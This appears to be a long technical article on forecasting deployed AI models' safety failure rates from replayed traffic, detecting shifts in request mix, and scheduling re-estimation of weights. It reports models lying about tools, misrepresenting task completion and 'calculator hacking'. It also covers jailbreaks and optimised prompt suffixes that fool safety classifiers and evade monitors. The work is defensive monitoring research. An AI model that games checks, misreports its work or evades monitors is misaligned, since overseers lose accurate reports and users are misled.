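Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce because their results depend on files and websites that change. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk causing the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The separate Codex experiment instead used another model to simulate tool responses on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees. When this model had no extra resources, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated version of a task for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to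 49.5%, almost exactly chance, when the simulating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. The replayed failure rates for GPT-5.4 were also close to the real ones. An analyst forecasting agent traffic would do well to check the simulated tools before the age of the sample.

### Changes within a single release

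Forecasts from old traffic can also be wrong when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly failure rates during the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments. In the median category, the rate varied more within a release than between adjacent releases. Above the 75th percentile, it varied more between releases, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

The researchers drew their prefixes from long periods of traffic, hoping to cover more kinds of conversation and smooth out seasonal effects. They now think using only the most recent traffic might have been better. If the same model's rate differs between December and January, the average of the two is a worse starting point for a March forecast than the January rate alone.

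The evidence for this is suggestive at best. While a model is in use, OpenAI updates its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation) and makes other adjustments, so a weekly rate can change even if traffic doesn't. Newer prefixes wouldn't necessarily fix the resulting error, but a replay with the current system prompt might.

Some of the weekly variation must also be due to chance. The GPT-5 sample averages about 14,000 conversations a week. At that release's overall rates, a typical week would contain four or five cases of harassment and fewer than one self-harm violation. A week with two harassment cases could easily follow a week with six even if nothing had changed. The recommendation to use recent traffic is still sensible, but a shorter window contains even fewer failures.

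### Conversations two to three years old

The oldest traffic in the study comes from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the results with real failure rates in ChatGPT. The WildChat forecasts had a mean factor error of 2.44x, against 1.75x for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, somewhat better than chance.

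In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report larger errors from a larger version of this test. The two sets of figures are easy to confuse.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Categories | 20 | 19 |
| Mean error, all categories | 2.44x | Not reported |
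| Mean error, misalignment categories | 2.5x | 3.6x |
| The same, with the model's reasoning hidden from the grader | 3.1x | 4.0x |

The right comparison for the 3.6x error is the 2.5x error, since both cover only misalignment. Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences from the paper to the extra models. If the other three models' errors stayed the same and each model counts equally, o3 and GPT-5 must have averaged roughly 5x. The category lists also differ slightly, since the larger test adds biological risk and drops evaluation awareness and sexual content involving minors. The 1.75x error for recent traffic is a three-model figure, so dividing 3.6 by 1.75 would exaggerate how much using WildChat increases the error.

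Sheahan and Carroll report raw factor errors about 37 times as large in the six categories they link most closely to agentic work as in the other categories. The six include lying about tools, fabricating facts and misrepresenting whether a task is complete. A few very large misses probably dominate the raw average, which doesn't reflect a typical forecast, since 95% of all their forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors in the agentic categories were also significantly larger on a separate score that allows for small counts. WildChat conversations are mostly short exchanges without tools, so they give a model few opportunities to lie about them.

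Some of a model's own habits do appear when it answers prompts from old conversations. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts about as often as in real use, even though nobody in 2023 could have provoked that behaviour in the older models. Almost any large collection of ordinary questions may therefore be enough to measure a failure that occurs on ordinary questions, but measuring one that depends on a new kind of task requires traffic that contains the task.

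WildChat differs from ChatGPT traffic in more than age, so the rise from 1.75x to 2.44x may not be due only to two or three years of ageing. WildChat's users sought out a free service and agreed to publish what they wrote, which would discourage many people from asking about their health or their marriage. About 67% of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. The earlier replies in each conversation come from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Any of these differences could raise the error, and some could hide the effect of age by moving a rate in the opposite direction. Both averages also include environment error, which may make the two sources look more alike than they are.

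A cleaner test would replay traffic of several ages from the same product through the same model. Williams and colleagues came close by running GPT-5.2 on both GPT-5 conversations and the newer GPT-5.1 ones, but they chart the resulting rates without summarising the errors. For now, the ten-week and WildChat results can't be combined to show how quickly forecasts lose accuracy as the traffic ages.

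### New features, rare failures and attackers

These forecasts all concern models that people used in broadly similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that the method can handle a large, sudden change in what a model can do. If an assistant gains access to users' email accounts, the old conversations contain no requests to use that access, and replaying ten times as many won't supply any. Those requests have to come from new test prompts or from traffic collected during an early, limited release.

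Rare failures are hard to forecast for a different reason, which is that old traffic may contain the right requests but too few of them. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If one conversation in ten million produces a failure, replaying a million conversations has about a 10% chance of finding one. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble and then correcting the rate for the oversampling, but this requires knowing which conversations those are.

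Unknown kinds of failure must be even more common to be detected. In the GPT-5.4 outcomes, the researchers searched for new forms of misalignment and found none. Their calculation assumes that the automated audit notices anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A failure must occur about 20 times on average, or once in 35,000 conversations, to be nearly certain of appearing at least ten times. There is little evidence for the assumption about the audit. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that failure was fairly common and was the only new one available to test it on.

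The study is least informative about attackers, because every prefix records what someone sent to the previous model. If the new model refuses a recorded jailbreak, the replay counts a safe reply and stops, but the attacker might rephrase the request and succeed on a later attempt. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, although they tested this only in preliminary experiments.

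The outcomes also come from GPT-5.4 conversations in the second and third weeks after release, when attackers had had little time to learn the new model's weaknesses and share what worked. The 2.5x limit on prefix error is therefore weak evidence about attacks over a longer period, since a jailbreak that spread in April would not have appeared in either the forecast or the outcome.

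## How to detect that traffic has changed

An analyst who can't tell how quickly a forecast loses accuracy can still check whether current traffic resembles the sample behind it. The check needs only requests, not graded replies, so it can run far more often than a full safety test. It has five steps:

1. Freeze a reference sample, normally the traffic that supplied the current weights.
2. Draw new samples from the same products in the same way, covering whole weeks.
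3. Compare each new sample with the reference, using a statistic that grows as the two move apart.
4. Run the same comparison on periods when nothing important changed, and set the alarm threshold high enough that few of them trigger it.
5. After an alarm, work out whether the change affects the safety rate.

Much of this procedure comes from older work on image classifiers. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of summarising images and testing whether two sets of them differ. The three comparisons below all appear in it.

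### Three ways to compare samples

The simplest method is to count the requests in each group. An analyst might sort 50,000 old and 50,000 new requests into the three groups of the running example and find that the share of attacks has doubled.

| Request group | Old sample | New sample | Expected in each if the mix is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 49,000 | 48,950 | 48,975 |
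| Sensitive requests | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Attacks | 50 | 100 | 75 |

Pearson's chi-squared test compares the observed counts *O* with the expected counts *E*, adding up over both samples:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The result is 16.7. If the mix had not changed, chance would produce a value above 5.99 only 5% of the time, so this is a clear sign that it has changed. Dividing by the expected count makes the test sensitive to small groups, so the 50 extra attacks contribute almost all of the total, while the 50 missing ordinary requests contribute 0.03.

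Group counts can't reveal a change inside a group, but classifier scores sometimes can. Many safety classifiers give each request a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be harmful. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes every possible score *x* and finds the share of old requests, F_old(x), and of new requests, F_new(x), that score *x* or less. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

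D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

If 90% of old requests but only 78% of new ones score 0.1 or less, and the gap is no larger at any other score, D is 0.12. With 1,000 requests in each sample, the threshold at the usual 5% significance level is about 0.06, so the test raises an alarm.

Rabanser and colleagues detected 70% of their simulated changes by running KS tests on a classifier's probabilities for 1,000 new images, against 46% with a chi-squared test on its predicted classes. But the KS test is poor at detecting growth in a rare group. When attacks rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of requests, only a thousandth of the traffic has changed, so the KS statistic D can rise by at most 0.001. Each sample would need about 3.7 million requests for the 5% threshold to fall that low, whereas the chi-squared test detected the same change with 50,000.

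The third method compares the texts themselves. An embedding model turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings lie close together. A kernel function then converts the distance between any two requests into a similarity between 0 and 1. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines three averages:

MMD² = (similarity within old) + (similarity within new) − 2 × (similarity between old and new)

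If these averages are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.35, MMD² is 0.12. Two samples of the same traffic would give a value near zero. To set the threshold, the analyst pools the samples, splits the pool at random 1,000 times and recalculates MMD² for each split. The original value triggers an alarm if it exceeds 95% of the recalculated ones.

MMD can detect a new kind of request before anyone has created a group for it, such as the email tasks that the three-group classifier would count as ordinary. However, it requires comparing every pair of requests, about 50 million pairs within a single sample of 10,000. It also doesn't show what changed. To find that out, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old examples from new ones, then looked at the examples it scored as most likely to be new.

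### How many requests a test needs

Two numbers determine the sample size, apart from the size of the change. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the power is the chance of detecting a real change. To detect a rise in a group's share from *p* to *q* with 5% significance and 80% power, each sample needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

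| Change | Requests in each sample |
|---|---|
| Any group, from 10% to 12% | 3,800 |
| Sensitive requests, from 1.9% to 2.9% | 3,700 |
| Attacks, from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| Overall failures, from 58.8 to 88.8 per 100,000 | 129,000 |

The last two rows describe the same event, since doubling the attacks raises the overall failure rate by 30 per 100,000. Detecting it from the extra failures takes over five times as many requests as detecting it by counting attacks, and someone has to grade the reply to each request.

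If a large reference sample gives the old share of attacks almost exactly, about 10,000 new requests are enough to detect the doubling. Classifier errors increase the number needed. If the classifier catches every attack but also flags 0.5% of other requests, false positives outnumber real attacks five to one before the doubling. The flagged share then rises only from 0.6% to 0.7%, and each sample needs about 102,000 requests.

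The formula also assumes that requests are independent. If attacks arrive in runs of ten from the same account, 50 attacks carry about as much information as five separate ones. Sampling one request per account or conversation reduces this problem, but the result must then be reweighted to estimate shares of requests.

### Why repeated checks need a different test

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is suitable for one look at the data. An analyst who runs it every week on independent samples has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dividing the 5% among 52 tests would fix this, but the analyst has to set the number of tests in advance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) points out that this correction is also too cautious when the tests overlap, because it ignores the dependence between them.

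A sequential test allows the analyst to check after every request. One version works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The analyst starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each request:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(x − μ)]

Here *x* is 1 for an attack and 0 for anything else, μ is the reference share of attacks, and λ is the size of the bet, which the analyst must choose before seeing the request. With μ at 0.1% and λ at 1, each attack roughly doubles the wealth and every other request reduces it by 0.1%. If the share is 0.1%, these gains and losses balance on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to one in 20, so an alarm at 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the test runs.

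If attacks double to 0.2%, this bet reaches 20 after roughly 8,000 requests on average, assuming the change happens at the start. The fixed bet usually loses during a quiet period, so after 100,000 quiet requests it would typically need about 87,000 more to detect the doubling. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every time point and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives up the lifetime guarantee, so the analyst has to judge the system by its average time between false alarms.

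The guarantee also requires the true reference value, which analysts have to estimate. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) simulated a betting test on classifier scores. The false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the true average score, 4.5% with an average estimated from 500 scores, and 2.2% with an average estimated from 2,000.

### A trial on safety classifiers

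The main experiment in Leong's paper applies the KS procedure to four classifiers that judge whether prompts are harmful. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five altered collections, including paraphrased harmful requests and known jailbreaks. Four classifiers, five collections, two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 test cells. The paper is a single-author preprint that uses constructed changes, and its current version makes nineteen corrections to the previous one.

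The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. To calibrate it, Leong ran 50 streams without a change, recorded the highest KS statistic in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. Using the maxima accounts for the repeated comparisons within a stream, but only for streams about as long as those 50.

Leong counted a change as detected if the monitor raised an alarm after the change began and raised none on a matching stream without a change. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 cells (86.8%), with a mean delay of about 40 requests at a window of 100. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 changed streams, so all 106 failures were false alarms. The calibration and control streams shared prompts, so false alarms could be more common on new traffic.

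The short delay is weak evidence about ordinary drift, because these streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only some of the later prompts were altered, the KS monitor reached 80% detection only when altered prompts made up 20% of the stream. CUSUM and EWMA, which accumulate small deviations, reached the same detection rate at 4%, after more than 900 requests. That 4% is still forty times the 0.1-point rise in attacks in the running example.

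Varied traffic can also raise the false-alarm rate. Leong calibrated the monitor for one classifier on a single dataset of harmless prompts, then ran it on a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, even though Leong had removed every prompt that the classifier scored as probably harmful. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM gave false alarms on every stream in one run of this test but on only 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong did not resolve the conflict. An assistant's real traffic is even more varied, so an analyst should calibrate on deployment traffic, including weekends and holidays.

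Leong also tried to adjust the classifiers after an alarm without collecting new labels. The method trains a second model to tell old requests from new ones by their embeddings, then uses it to give more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the two sets so completely that nearly all the old examples received the same minimum weight, which left them weighted much as before relative to one another.

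This failure is easy to miss. Analysts often check a reweighting by its effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which drops when a few examples dominate. Here the weights were equal, so it stayed at its maximum of 300 even though the adjustment had failed. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions largely restored the adjustment for two classifiers on one type of change. Anyone who reweights old graded replies to update a safety rate could have the same problem.

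### Detecting a new source of attacks

Jailbreak detectors lose accuracy as attack methods change, so a developer also needs to know when a new method appears. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) presents a detector that tests whether any known attack method could have produced a stream of attack prompts. A switch from one known method to another changes the traffic but shouldn't trigger an alarm.

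The detector reads the model's internal representation of each prompt and measures how far it lies from the prompts of each known method. It then compares this distance with those of *n* stored prompts from the same method:

p = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 99 stored prompts are at least as far away, p is 0.05. A version called Persist-3 averages −ln p over the latest ten prompts, separately for each known method, and raises an alarm when the smallest average stays at or above a threshold for three consecutive steps. An alarm therefore requires evidence against every known method. Another version, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

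Qian and colleagues tested eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of switches to an unknown method and SR-DKW detected 64.8%. Neither gave a false alarm in 1,835 streams that stayed with one known method. Unknown methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. The correlation between detection rate and distance from the nearest known method was 0.98.

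These streams contained only attacks. In deployment, another classifier would first have to find the attacks among ordinary requests, and it might miss the new kind. Prompts from different attackers also arrive interleaved, and Qian and colleagues found that detection suffered most when known attacks interrupted the unknown ones. The method therefore seems better suited to following one suspicious account than to monitoring all traffic at once.

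### Interpreting alarms and silence

An alarm may reflect a harmless change. Suppose coding and writing requests each make up 49% of the 50,000-request sample, and one percentage point of traffic moves from writing to coding. The chi-squared statistic is 10.2, well above the 5% threshold of 7.8 for four groups, but the safety rate doesn't change because the two groups are equally safe. Such alarms are more common with larger samples, because smaller changes are enough to trigger them.

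A detected change can be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a real example in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their test detected a difference between its training and test images, partly because the sixes slant differently, but the difference did not harm the classifier. Leong's monitor also reacted to harmless text. One altered collection had harmful passages hidden inside long prompts, but the software cut each prompt to 1,000 characters. Two-thirds of the shortened prompts contained only the harmless text around the passages, but the monitor still raised alarms.

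The analyst can check whether an alarm matters by recalculating the safety rate with the new shares and the old failure rates. A large change in the safety rate justifies re-estimating the weights ahead of schedule. But the failure rates may have changed too, so the analyst should also grade some of the requests that look least like the reference.

The absence of an alarm doesn't prove safety either, because a better jailbreak can raise the failure rate on attacks without changing any group's share of traffic. An attack can also evade the monitor by fooling the classifier it relies on. Leong tested 22 prompts with endings that a program had optimised to make one classifier score them as safe. A monitor using that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing two classifiers may help. In a separate test, a classifier that the attack had not targeted disagreed strongly with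 the targeted one on 37 of 49 such prompts.

Checking whether each group's failure rate has changed requires labelling new replies. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the failure rate on attacks takes about 160 labelled replies in each period, but finding that many attacks in random traffic requires sorting through about 160,000 requests. Detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.035% on ordinary requests takes about 56,500 labelled replies in each period.

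Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their sequential test for labels of this kind. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current failure rate exceeds an upper bound on the reference rate plus a tolerance, so changes too small to matter don't trigger it. When traffic keeps drifting, the test tracks the average failure rate since monitoring began, which can hide a late change. If the rate rises from 58.8 to 88.8 after 40 stable weeks, the average takes another 20 weeks to rise by 10.

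*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) avoids the cost of labelling by tracking estimated errors instead. Such methods depend on assumptions about the accuracy of the estimates, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, consider hard to validate. Their own method combines many machine labels with a few trusted ones:

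estimated rate = machine rate on the large sample + (trusted rate − machine rate) on the small sample

Suppose a grader marks 27% of 10,000 replies to attacks as unsafe. On another 500 replies, it marks 26% as unsafe, while human reviewers mark 31%. Adding that 5-point difference to the grader's 27% gives an estimate of 32%. If the grader and the reviewers disagree on 7% of the 500, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. Reaching that precision with human labels alone would take nearly 1,400 of them. The method works less well for ordinary requests. If one reply in 10,000 is a failure, a sample of 500 human labels has a 95% chance of containing no failures, so it would rarely reveal any that the grader had missed.

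## How often to re-estimate the weights

To re-estimate a weight, an analyst labels a fresh sample of requests and counts how many fall in each group. Deciding how many weeks of older labels to include is harder. Including more weeks reduces random error, but the oldest requests come from a mix of traffic that has since changed.

Take a single group whose share of traffic is *w*, and suppose the share moves in one direction by *d* each week. The analyst labels *m* random requests a week and uses the group's share of the last *n* weeks of labels as its weight. With *nm* labels, the sampling variance is w(1 − w)/(nm). The average label is about n/2 weeks old, so the estimate lags behind the current share by about dn/2. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of this lag:

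MSE ≈ w(1 − w)/(nm) + (dn/2)²

A longer window shrinks the first term and increases the second. The error is lowest where the derivative with respect to *n* is zero:

−w(1 − w)/(n²m) + d²n/2 = 0

n = [2w(1 − w)/(m d²)]^(1/3)

### Two worked windows

Suppose the analyst labels 5,000 requests a week. For a group whose share of traffic is 2% and drifts by 0.05 percentage points a week, the formula gives a window of 3.2 weeks. For a group whose share is 0.1% and drifts by 0.002 points a week, it gives 10 weeks. The typical errors below are square roots of the mean squared error, in percentage points.

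| Window | 2% group | 0.1% group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| 3 weeks | 0.14 | 0.026 |
| 10 weeks | 0.26 | 0.017 |
| 26 weeks | 0.65 | 0.027 |

Both groups drift by 2 to 2.5% of their share each week. The smaller group needs a longer window because a week of labels contains only about five of its requests, compared with 100 from the larger group. A single window would therefore be too long for some groups and too short for others.

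The drift rate *d* has to be estimated from earlier samples, but a rough value is usually enough. If the true drift is twice the analyst's guess, the best window is only 37% shorter than the one the formula gave. ChatGPT's non-work share rose by about 0.4 points a week in the year to June 2025. At that pace, the best window for this share would be just under two weeks.

Drift makes additional labels less useful. With the best window, the typical error is proportional to the cube root of d/m, so halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many without drift.

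### How long an estimate lasts

After *h* weeks without an update, the lag is about d(n/2 + h). For the 2% group with a three-week window, the lag is 0.075 points on the day of the estimate and 0.2 points after two and a half weeks. An analyst who can tolerate a lag of 0.2 points therefore has to update the weight every two to three weeks.

For the 0.1% group, a reasonable limit on the error from lag is 0.02 points. If this group is the attacks in the running example, an error of that size changes the safety rate by about 10%. With a ten-week window, the error from lag reaches this limit after five weeks. These limits exclude random error, which adds about 0.11 points for the larger group and 0.014 points for the smaller one, however recent the update.

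An estimate that will stay in use for a while should be based on newer data. If the 2% weight must still be as accurate as possible two and a half weeks later, the best window shrinks from about three weeks to two. Processing time also reduces how long an estimate can be used. If reviewers need two weeks to label a sample, the weight can be used for only half a week before its lag passes 0.2 points.

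An analyst who labels requests every week can update the weights weekly by dropping the oldest week and adding the newest. Longer intervals make sense when labelling happens in separate campaigns, or when each new set of weights means rerunning tests and recalculating past rates. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) treats the similar decision about retraining as a trade-off between the cost of updating and the cost of errors. If the cost of an error rises with the square of its size and each estimate starts almost up to date, the best interval grows with the cube root of the cost of an update, so an update that costs eight times as much justifies waiting twice as long.

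### Where labels reduce the error most

In the running example, an error of 0.01 points in the share of attacks changes the safety rate R by 3 failures per 100,000, while the same error in the share of sensitive requests changes it by 0.1. Even with the best windows, the typical error of 0.017 points in the share of attacks changes R by about 5 failures per 100,000, while an error of 0.14 points in the share of a sensitive group changes it by 1.4.

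If the analyst draws *N* requests at random and knows the group failure rates, the variance of R due to the weights is

Var(R) = (Σ w_k r_k² − R²)/N

Attacks make up 0.1% of traffic but contribute 98% of the sum. With 50,000 labels, the standard error is 4.3 per 100,000, almost entirely because only about 50 of the labeled requests are attacks. Most of the labels went to ordinary requests, whose exact share hardly affects the sum.

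The remedy is to label more of the requests that are likely to be dangerous and then correct for the oversampling. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to posts that break a policy. The system is more likely to select posts with more views or higher risk scores from a safety model. It then weights each selected post in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which removes the bias towards risky posts. In three policy areas, this sampling method raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6 to 11.4 for the same number of labels.

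An analyst could do something similar with the classifier from the previous section, which flags every attack but also flags about five other requests for each attack. If the analyst labels 2,500 flagged and 2,500 unflagged requests each week, the flagged half will contain about 417 attacks, compared with five in a random sample of 5,000 requests. The weekly standard error falls from 0.045 points to 0.0045, and the best window shortens from ten weeks to about two.

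This gain depends on the classifier missing almost no attacks. Even if none of the 2,500 unflagged requests is an attack, missed attacks could still make up as much as 0.12% of traffic, at 95% confidence, which is more than the estimated share of all attacks. A single attack among those requests would represent 0.04% of traffic and add 12 failures per 100,000 to R. A sensible compromise is to use two weeks of flagged requests and at least ten weeks of unflagged ones. That lowers the limit on missed attacks from 0.12% to 0.012%, although the unflagged estimate will be slow to reflect a new kind of attack that gets past the classifier.

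Sampling too heavily from high scores also widens the confidence interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, making selection depend on the score narrowed the interval by 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few low-scoring violations then had very large weights. Using a degraded score barely biased the estimates but widened the interval by up to 63%, so an out-of-date classifier reduces precision even when the correction works.

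Dobi and colleagues report that labels from language models cost about 95% less than human review, and that Pinterest uses 10,000 to 100,000 of them a day per policy area. At that price, the budget for 5,000 human labels would buy 100,000 model labels. If those labels were correct, the best window for the 0.1% group would shrink to less than four weeks and the typical error would fall to 0.006 points.

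They won't all be correct, and a longer window does nothing to remove systematic mistakes. If a labeller catches a fraction *s* of attacks and wrongly marks a fraction *f* of other requests as attacks, the measured share is

measured share = s × w + f × (1 − w)

With w at 0.1%, s at 90% and f at 0.1%, the measured share is 0.19%, which overstates R by about 27 per 100,000. The analyst can correct this by subtracting f from the measured share and dividing by s − f, but must first estimate s and f from human labels. For violations that people rarely see, Meta publishes only an upper limit on their share of views. A developer with too few labelled attacks could likewise publish only upper limits on its weights.

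### When the drift rate is unknown

Computer scientists have studied how to choose a window since the early 1990s, mostly for programs that learn to classify examples while the world changes. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) kept the mix of examples fixed and let the correct labels change. This resembles a developer revising its policy on medical advice while users keep asking the same questions. If the correct label changes for at most a fraction Δ of examples at each step, a learner that uses only recent examples can keep its error rate below ε when Δ is less than ε²/*v*, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, where *v* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the learner's possible rules are. For two common types of rule, Helmbold and Long proved that no method could tolerate much faster drift.

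*Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) lets the mix of examples change, which is closer to traffic drift. Its upper limit on the error falls as examples accumulate, then levels off at a value that depends on the rate of change. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) lets the examples and their labels drift together. To stay within ε of the best possible rule, the learner needs the drift per step to be below about ε³/v. Halving ε therefore requires drift eight times slower, the same cube-root relationship as in the window formula.

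In those results, drift includes every change in the mix, even changes that don't affect the error. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, measure drift by discrepancy, the largest change in average loss for any rule the learner might use. For a safety rate with fixed group failure rates, the equivalent is |Σ r_k Δw_k|. By this measure, replacing writing requests with equally safe coding requests causes no drift. Their best window is proportional to (v/Δ²)^(1/3), where Δ is now a limit on the discrepancy per step. The guarantee requires independent examples, bounded losses and a known value of Δ.

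*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removes the need to know Δ. Its method starts with the most recent observation and keeps doubling the window until doubling would change the estimate by more than sampling error can explain. It then keeps the shorter window. If the observations are independent and the analyst can bound the sampling error, the estimate's error is, with high probability, within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee, apart from a very small extra term.

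That constant matters in practice. A simplified version for the 2% group stops when two estimates differ by more than two standard errors. The table gives average values, in percentage points, for steady drift of 0.05 points a week.

| Windows compared | Average difference | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 weeks | 0.025 | 0.39 |
| 2 and 4 weeks | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 4 and 8 weeks | 0.10 | 0.19 |
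| 8 and 16 weeks | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The method would typically keep eight weeks of data, with an error of about 0.21 points, compared with 0.14 for the three-week window. Not knowing *d* therefore increases the error moderately. But Mazzetto and Upfal's own stopping rule uses much wider margins, which don't account for how little a rare group's share varies by chance. With 5,000 labels a week, that rule would take far longer to detect this drift.

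The method in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) suits weekly labels better. It accepts a batch of samples from each period, estimates the variance from the data and compares each window with every shorter one. After a sudden jump, it does about as well as an analyst who knew when the jump happened and used only later data. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) estimates an entire mix at once and allows new groups to appear. However, it measures error by total variation distance, so an error of 0.02 points in the share of attacks counts no more than the same error in the share of coding. For a safety rate, choosing a separate window for each dangerous group is safer.

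### Calendar, alarms and known events

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared updating on a schedule with updating after an alarm, in 3,933 runs of classifiers on changing data. Each policy could retrain its classifier at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and a new version took effect only after a delay. One kind of alarm went off when recent errors passed a threshold. The other used ADWIN, which detects differences in average error between older and newer data. The figures below are average accuracies after the drift began, on artificial data and with the classifier frozen between updates.

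| Update policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly beat both alarms under abrupt and gradual drift. It did worse under recurring drift, but that difference could be due to chance. The threshold alarm used 66 to 77% of its updates on random fluctuations before the drift started. ADWIN, the other alarm, used only 30% of its updates under gradual drift because errors never rose sharply enough to trigger it. Schedules can skip updates when updates are slow. For example, every other update was skipped when updates were due every 500 steps but took 520 to complete.

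The study is a single-author preprint about retraining simple linear classifiers, with correct labels available immediately, so it is only indirect evidence about weights. Its most relevant result may be that the choice of retraining policy made no practical difference when the classifier also learned from each new example. Updating the weights with new labels every week is similar and would make the timing of larger updates less important.

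A sudden jump in a group's share of traffic can still make a scheduled estimate wrong. Suppose a launch raises the 2% group to 3% overnight. A week later, the average over a three-week window is 2.33%, which understates R by almost 7 per 100,000 if this is the sensitive group. The new week alone gives the right share on average, with a standard error of 0.24 points. The analyst should therefore drop the older weeks, and can match the precision of a three-week window by labelling 15,000 requests in the first week instead of 5,000. The developer knows the launch date, so it can arrange for those labels in advance.

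Alarms are most useful for changes that nobody planned, provided the analyst has calibrated them on ordinary traffic. Dasari suggests combining a regular schedule with extra updates after alarms but did not test the combination. It seems the best default for weights, with a separate budget for the extra updates so that false alarms can't use up the scheduled ones.

### When recent data mislead

Both the window formula and the finding that favours recent traffic can mislead when a change is seasonal. Suppose the 2% group consists of sensitive requests and rises to 2.5% for four weeks of holidays each year. A three-week window ending on the last day of the holidays gives 2.5%, which is right for the holidays but overstates R by 5 per 100,000 afterwards. A twelve-month average would give 2.04%, which is nearly right for the other 48 weeks.

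Comparing places with different calendars can separate seasonal changes from a trend. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a third-party summary of Anthropic's March report, coursework's share of Claude use fell between November 2025 and February 2026 by 12 points in countries where most students were on break and by 5 points where schools were open. If the share would otherwise have changed equally in both groups, the holidays account for about 7 of the 12 points. An analyst forecasting the next term would add those 7 points back for the countries on break. The other 5 are harder to interpret because the sample overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising, which brought in new users who did less coursework.

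### What privacy limits allow

A developer can use a long window without keeping conversations for long. Han and colleagues' calculations need only summary figures for each period. For a group's share, these are the number of labelled requests and how many of them are in the group. A developer that deletes conversations after 30 days can still use a ten-week window, or compare this December with last December, if it keeps the weekly counts.

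Deleting old conversations becomes a problem when the groups change. If an analyst creates a group for email tasks in June, its history can go back only as far as the surviving conversations. Dobi and colleagues periodically relabel old samples when policies change, but Pinterest also limits how long it keeps them. When the old text is gone, the analyst can label one month of traffic under both the old and new definitions and use the difference to connect the two series.

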